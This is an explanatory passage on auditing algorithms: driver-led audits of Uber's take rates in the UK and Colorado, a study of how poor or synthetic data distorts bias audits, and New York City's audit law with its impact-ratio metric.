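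In the UK, Uber took a fixed 25% of each fare until it introduced "dynamic pricing" in 2023. It now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for each trip. The company says its average share has stayed stable, and the audit confirmed this for the mean. But on some trips Uber kept more than half of the fare, and it tended to take a larger share of expensive fares.

An average can hide that pattern. If Uber takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average take rate over the two trips is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34%.

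Fifteen drivers helped choose what the audit measured, including how to define working time. Uber counts only the time spent driving to a passenger and carrying them. A UK employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a job. On Uber's definition, average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, fell from £37.01 in the year before dynamic pricing to £35.91 in the year after. On the tribunal's definition, it fell from £22.20 to £19.06. These figures are before fuel, insurance and other costs.

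Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The researchers found no clear reason for the difference, although the drivers who did better tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered. The audit did not compare men with women, who made up only 4% of the sample.

The drivers had volunteered through an advocacy group, so they may have had more problems with Uber than most of its roughly 100,000 UK drivers. The number of drivers and demand for rides also changed over the same period. The audit therefore shows that these drivers' pay fell, but not that dynamic pricing caused all of the fall.

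### From a union's data to a state law

The Colorado union had failed to pass a transparency bill in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The union suggested take rates as a topic, and the researchers proposed a sign in each car asking passengers to enter what they had paid. Drivers rejected this because a passenger's complaint could get them removed from the app. The researchers switched to Argyle, which can retrieve both the fare and the driver's pay.

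The results partly supported the drivers' suspicions. Drivers who answered a survey guessed, on average, that Uber took 55% of their fares. It actually took 33%, still more than the 21% they considered fair. When the numbers did not match members' experiences, organisers looked for other ways to produce data that did. They found individual rides where Uber took 80% or more of the fare especially persuasive.

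Calacci and colleagues removed rides on which Uber had lost money, which raises the average take rate. The UK audit included such rides, so the table doesn't show that Uber takes a larger share in Colorado than in the UK.

Colorado passed its law in June 2024. Since February 2025, it has required ride companies to show drivers and passengers how much the passenger paid and how much the driver received. Drivers can use these amounts to calculate the take rate for each trip. The law does not limit the take rate or set a minimum wage.

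FairFare's influence on the law is uncertain, and the law might have passed without the tool. Organisers said the data helped them decide what to demand and prepare for negotiations. But the researchers could not trace any phrase in the law to their findings, and their evaluation relied on one 45-minute interview with two organisers who hoped to keep working with them. One of the researchers also worked part-time for the union.

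The UK audit has not yet led to a comparable change. Worker Info Exchange has used it to call for better public data on ride companies. Around the end of 2024, Uber began showing UK drivers a weekly average take rate, but drivers cannot tell from it which trips had the highest rates.

### What happens when auditors get poor data?

Both driver audits depended on data that Uber could change or withhold. In the UK, a change to Uber's records prevented the researchers from calculating take rates for the year before dynamic pricing. A company can use a gap like this to dispute the result.

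In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured how much poor data affects audits for racial bias. They trained one model to predict reoffending among 25,835 people on parole in Georgia and another to predict public health insurance among 221,702 people in New York State. They then audited each model repeatedly with worse and worse data, and compared the results with an audit that used the full test set.

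Small samples could reverse the finding. In one test, the real gap between Black and white people was 7 percentage points. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, pointed to bias against the wrong group. Leaving out one important feature could also mislead an auditor who had to run the model on incomplete records. In models with a large bias, missing features made the bias look smaller.

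Synthetic data, which consists of artificial records that imitate real ones, was even worse. Organisations like it because it protects people's privacy, but one popular method produced records that suggested equal treatment whether the real model was slightly or severely biased. A company that released such data could appear cooperative while hiding the bias, perhaps unintentionally.

Simple totals worked much better. An organisation can count each group's correct and incorrect predictions, add a little random noise to protect individuals' identities, and publish the result. Auditors could reliably calculate the gaps between groups from these counts unless the sample was small or the noise very large. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only such counts to examine the childcare benefits algorithm, and its analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal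 proceedings.

Amsterdam gave reporters the same kind of totals for Smart Check. These revealed the bias against parents, which the city had missed. But the reporters had to trust the city to calculate the totals correctly, and the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it reran parts of its analysis. Auditors also can't use totals to check something nobody thought to ask about in advance, such as how the model treated migrant women.

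Zaccour and colleagues also found that auditors who cannot use the model can sometimes build a copy, if they know how it works and have enough real data. They rarely have both. Better access removes one of the easiest reasons to dismiss a finding, though it does not ensure that anyone will act.

### A law that requires an audit

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to conduct a bias audit before they screen workers with AI. The audit must use impact ratios, which compare selection rates between groups, as the four-fifths rule does. Because the law sets the metric, employers can't search for one that makes their software look fair, as Amsterdam could have done.

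A fixed metric has its own drawback, since a system can meet it by treating one group worse without treating the other any better. If not being investigated counts as the favourable result, Smart Check's original model gave that result to 65.4% of Dutch applicants and 47.0% of non-Dutch applicants, an impact ratio of 0.72. The city could have raised the ratio to 0.8 by investigating another 67 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants, chosen at random, without making any non-Dutch applicant better off.
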